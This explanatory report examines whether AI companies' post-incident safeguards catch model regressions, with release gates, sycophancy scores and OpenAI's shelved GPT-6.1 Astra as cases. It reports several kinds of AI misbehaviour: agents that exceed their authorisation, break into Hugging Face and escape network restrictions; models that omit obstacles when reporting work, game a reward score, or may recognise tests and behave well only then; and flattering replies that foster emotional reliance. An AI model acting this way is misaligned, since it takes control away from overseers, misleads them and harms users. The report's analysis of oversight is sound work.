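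Chance also makes strict gates hard to use. If a model gets the format right 99.5% of the time, a gate that requires 200 correct outputs out of 200 will block it 63% of the time, even if the old model was no better. Small test suites can miss real declines, since detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 90% takes about 430 prompts per version.

A customer can better judge whether an update caused a problem by running the same test prompts several times on the old and new versions on the same day, while the old one is still available. If only the new version fails repeatedly, the update is the likely cause. If both begin to fail, the cause is more likely to be the customer's own software or the provider's servers. Customers who can request a model only by its general name, not by version, can't make this comparison after the provider switches versions, so they need to save dated answers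 to their test prompts in advance.

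## Have the safeguards added after incidents worked?

Some of the safeguards seem to have helped, but the companies have published too little to show how much. The clearest sign that they helped is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model behaved worse than its predecessor in internal tests. OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that ChatGPT became less sycophantic after April 2025. But xAI and Anthropic each had another public failure within months of promising better checks.

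### What would count as success?

A safeguard could reduce the number of regressions, help the company notice them sooner, limit how many people they reach, or stop a bad release. One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. A company that starts updating its chatbot every week instead of every month may cause more regressions, yet affect fewer people if it catches most of them while each update is available to only 1% of users.

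Public incidents can't show how often safeguards work, because companies rarely publish the faults they catch before release. Suppose a company makes 100 changes in a year, 10 of which contain a serious fault, and its tests catch 9 of those faults. Outsiders see one incident. The next year it makes 300 changes, 30 with serious faults, and its tests catch 28. Outsiders see two incidents and may conclude that testing has got worse, although the share of faults caught has risen from 90% to 93%.

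A year without public incidents is also weak evidence that safeguards worked. If a company averages two public incidents a year, at random times, about one year in seven will pass without any, even if it changes nothing. Incident counts depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic has published two detailed postmortems about Claude, and a company that had the same faults but didn't disclose them would look safer.

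Developers publish safety reports called system cards, which disclose some of the declines they find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.6% on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.2. On the hardest conversations the score fell from 42.0% to 40.1%, though on a third version of the test it rose by about 2 points. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for missing information, so it might, for example, recommend a painkiller without asking whether the user was pregnant. The testing worked in that it found a weakness, but OpenAI released the model with that weakness.

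Detection time would be a more direct measure, and two recent OpenAI incidents allow a rough comparison. Both happened during internal testing or training. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of it a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and then added more monitoring of its agents. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

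A fall from a week to 15 minutes is impressive, even allowing for the differences between the two incidents. In September, most of the delay instead came after the alert, while people were presumably working out what had happened and what to do.

### Has ChatGPT become less sycophantic?

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, about three months after promising to add such tests to its release process. On a fixed set of prompts that resembled real conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

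These are large improvements, and the second measurement is the kind OpenAI lacked in April. But the company gave only the relative change, so outsiders can't tell whether sycophantic replies fell from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. It also compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o then in use, not with the update it had withdrawn.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests relied on a similar score, the model may partly have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic. Human graders who had no part in designing the reward could have checked for this. OpenAI had made a related mistake with the April update, when it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it.

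#### What the sycophancy scores left out

In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum on sensitive conversations, comparing the August version of GPT-5 with an updated one. The table shows the share of answers that followed OpenAI's guidelines in conversations the company chose because they were difficult.

| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
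| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI estimated that answers that broke its guidelines on these subjects became 65% to 80% less common in real use. It also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models.

The October results are encouraging, but the August column shows that the earlier success was narrow. At launch, GPT-5 did well on sycophancy but followed the guidelines on emotional reliance only half the time. If a user writes that the chatbot is the only one they need to talk to, for example, a reply such as "I'm always here, whenever you want me" doesn't flatter the user, but it encourages them to withdraw from other people.

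The August model also did worse in an outside test than OpenAI's launch figures suggested. In the 20-turn conversations about delusions from the previous section, bad behaviour far outnumbered good in August, but good outnumbered bad by early October. OpenAI's own results also show that the model improved during the autumn.

#### Better test scores, worse results in use

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI changed its method again by introducing the conversations with simulated users described earlier. Its older tests used prewritten conversations and graded only the final reply. The new tests grade every reply, which can reveal a chatbot that responds sensibly at first but gives in to the user after ten messages.

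The score is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policies, so a conversation can score well despite containing a dangerous reply. If a chatbot writes 20 replies and one of them tells a user that their neighbours really are spying on them, the chatbot scores 95%. The share of conversations with no violations would show more clearly how often users received a dangerous reply.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models on all these simulated conversations. But the model did worse in OpenAI's measurements of real conversations, where Williams and colleagues found that replies encouraging emotional reliance were about two and a half times as common as with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

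The two results measure different things. Most real users are less difficult than the simulated ones, and the subjects people raised may have changed between the two releases. The behaviour was also still rare, at 32 cases per 100,000 replies, and some of the flagged replies may have been grading mistakes. Still, OpenAI's own count showed that emotional reliance rose, when someone who read only the system card would have expected it to fall.

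The same card reported the early trial of deployment simulation on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI used mainly as a check for regressions. OpenAI wrote that it would have investigated a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories. It took the results as a sign that "very significant increases" in misbehaviour were unlikely. The new safeguard did check for calculator hacking, a minor form of dishonesty, but failed to predict its threefold rise.

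Sycophancy itself has become harder to track. The section on basic safety tests in GPT-5.4's card has no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on simulated mental health conversations and several on deception, but none named after sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, adds a test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy but report the results under another heading or not report them.

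Readers also cannot reliably track trends across system cards, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, and these can differ from the figures it published when that model came out. OpenAI could solve this by rerunning a fixed set of old models and prompts for every release.

### Did the promises prevent the next fault?

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations on 17 September 2025. Less than six months later, on 4 March 2026, came the first of the three changes that made Claude Code worse. Anthropic then wrote that "neither our internal usage nor evals initially reproduced the issues identified", which is very close to what had gone wrong the first time.

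In Anthropic's defence, it had developed the 2025 evaluations to tell whether its serving software was working or broken, and the 2026 faults were in a default setting, the harness and the system prompt. Anthropic wrote that it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had taken weeks to find the faults in that software. If the new evaluations made the quick confirmation possible, they worked as intended, but Anthropic did not say how it confirmed this.

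This defence is only partly convincing, because Anthropic had also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems", and for a Claude Code user the production system includes the harness and the prompt. A test sent directly to the model through the API would pass even if Claude Code was forgetting why it had edited a file. The next faults came from parts of the system other than the one Anthropic had repaired.

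The dates don't settle whether Anthropic got faster. This table leaves out the lower reasoning effort, which was a deliberate choice.

| Fault | Reached users | First fix or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most probable token lost in Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
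| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The average is shorter in 2026, but with two faults in one year and three in the other, a single slow repair determines which year has the shorter average. Using the date a fix began can also make the company's repair look faster than it was. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September 2025, but the correction did not reach all customers on Amazon Bedrock until 18 September, the day after the postmortem and 44 days after the fault began.

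Among these repairs, the length limit gives the best evidence that internal testing can work, because Anthropic's engineers found the drop by ablation within four days of release. But they were running those tests because customers had been complaining for weeks about other faults. Anthropic has promised to test every prompt change broadly, which would mean running the same test before release.

The comparison is less favourable to xAI. It made its first set of promises on 15 May 2025, and Grok began praising Hitler 53 days later. Old instructions had returned with an update and stayed active for 16 hours. The promised review of prompt edits might have missed them, but the promised round-the-clock monitoring should have stopped them sooner.

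Some of OpenAI's promises from May 2025 are too vague to test this way. The company said it planned to introduce an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", but gave no start date, number of volunteers or rule for which launches would qualify. A single alpha would satisfy that promise, and it's hard to see what would count as breaking it. Outsiders also can't see how much weight the company now gives to spot checks.

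The promise to block launches over bad behaviour is different, because a stopped launch can become public.

### The launch that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The reports did not name the evaluations or give scores.

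They did describe two kinds of problem with GPT-6.1. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by carrying on without asking permission or using outside tools when that was unsafe, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Jain told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

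The same model had become less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain thinks it is difficult to avoid both laziness and overeagerness. For example, if a user asks an agent to update a website and the agent has no password for the server, a lazy agent gives up, while an overeager one searches the user's files, finds an administrator's password and uses it. The user wanted the agent to stop and ask, but training that rewards finished tasks may favour the overeager agent.

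#### Was this behaviour testing or frontier-risk testing?

OpenAI had already slowed the release of the original GPT-6 Astra that summer. In August, it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That concern falls under frontier-risk testing, which assesses how much harm a model could do, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of how it acted when given a task, which falls under behaviour testing.

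The decision therefore fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 even though it had improved at finishing difficult tasks, which customers care about.

But the two kinds of testing overlap here, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is much more dangerous if it can also break into computers. A chatbot that praises bad business ideas poses no such threat, so the GPT-6.1 case isn't evidence that OpenAI would now stop a launch because of flattery.

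OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful in September. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another of its models had got into an Australian health database, and it had just paused most work with tools on its most capable models. A release in October would have been awkward even without the 2025 promise.

Like GPT-6.1, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, highlights examples such as deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials without permission. This seems similar to the fault that stopped GPT-6.1, yet OpenAI released Sol in June 2026. Sol was later among the models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

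GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than Sol, or OpenAI may have raised its release standard after July. A higher standard would be an improvement, but it would have come from a later incident than GPT-4o's. To determine which explanation is right, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and the level at which OpenAI blocks a release.

#### What happened next

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, so the company had not abandoned the 6.1 series altogether.

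The successor, GPT-6.2, had only partly recovered. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found it similar to the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. For example, an agent might report that it had moved a company's customer records to a new database without mentioning that 300 of them failed to copy.

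Inaccurate reporting was one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI shipped GPT-6.2, which still reported less accurately than the model it replaced. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without scores for GPT-6.1.

OpenAI started publishing more about this fault. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna both have a section headed "Blocker Deception". The heading does not appear in the contents of the September card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have added the test because of what it found in GPT-6.1, or it may have already been running the test privately.

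The new card also describes a fault that OpenAI caught before release. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 was easier to trick into breaking its rules, so the company adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thought the adjustment solved only part of the problem.

Mowshowitz was more worried that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because it misbehaved during testing. A later model with the same habits might recognise the test, behave well and reach users. He therefore reads unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but scores would also stay the same if the models' behaviour had not changed. More comparisons between test results and real use, like those Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4, would help show which explanation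 is correct.

### Who can check from outside?

A few organisations test models with the developers' cooperation. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

Outside testers' results can differ from the company's. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install.

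The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Part of OpenAI's evidence came from its employees' everyday coding tasks, whereas AISI set up a hacking exercise. A model can become more careful with an employee's files and also more reckless when its task is to break into a system. Without AISI's test, the public would have had only the favourable finding.

Outside testers are less able to check how a company interprets its own results. After the release of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that a monitor had become substantially worse at judging the model's behaviour from its written reasoning on two sets of tests, Memory and Anti-Scheming. Staff read examples and concluded that much of the decline came from mismatched grading. In some cases, the model tried to do something wrong and then admitted it, and one grader counted this as misconduct while the monitor did not. OpenAI decided to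 omit both sets from future system cards until it had repaired them.

The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out every alternative. But when a company sets aside an unfavourable test after reading private examples, outsiders have to trust its judgment. Publishing a few dozen of those examples would let others grade them too.

A test of the finished model also can't show whether the company listened to its own staff. An auditor with access to internal records could list every concern testers raised about the last ten releases and compare those concerns with what managers decided. That would directly test OpenAI's promise to give spot checks more weight.

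The law is unlikely to require this for ordinary regressions, such as a coding assistant that becomes forgetful. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. A sycophantic update that contributed to a suicide could fall under that duty. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, which might cover a chatbot that encouraged delusions on a large scale.

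Illinois's audits, due from 2028, will cover such faults only if auditors are required to look beyond severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed that framework in April 2025 could have approved the GPT-4o release without learning that the testers had doubts.
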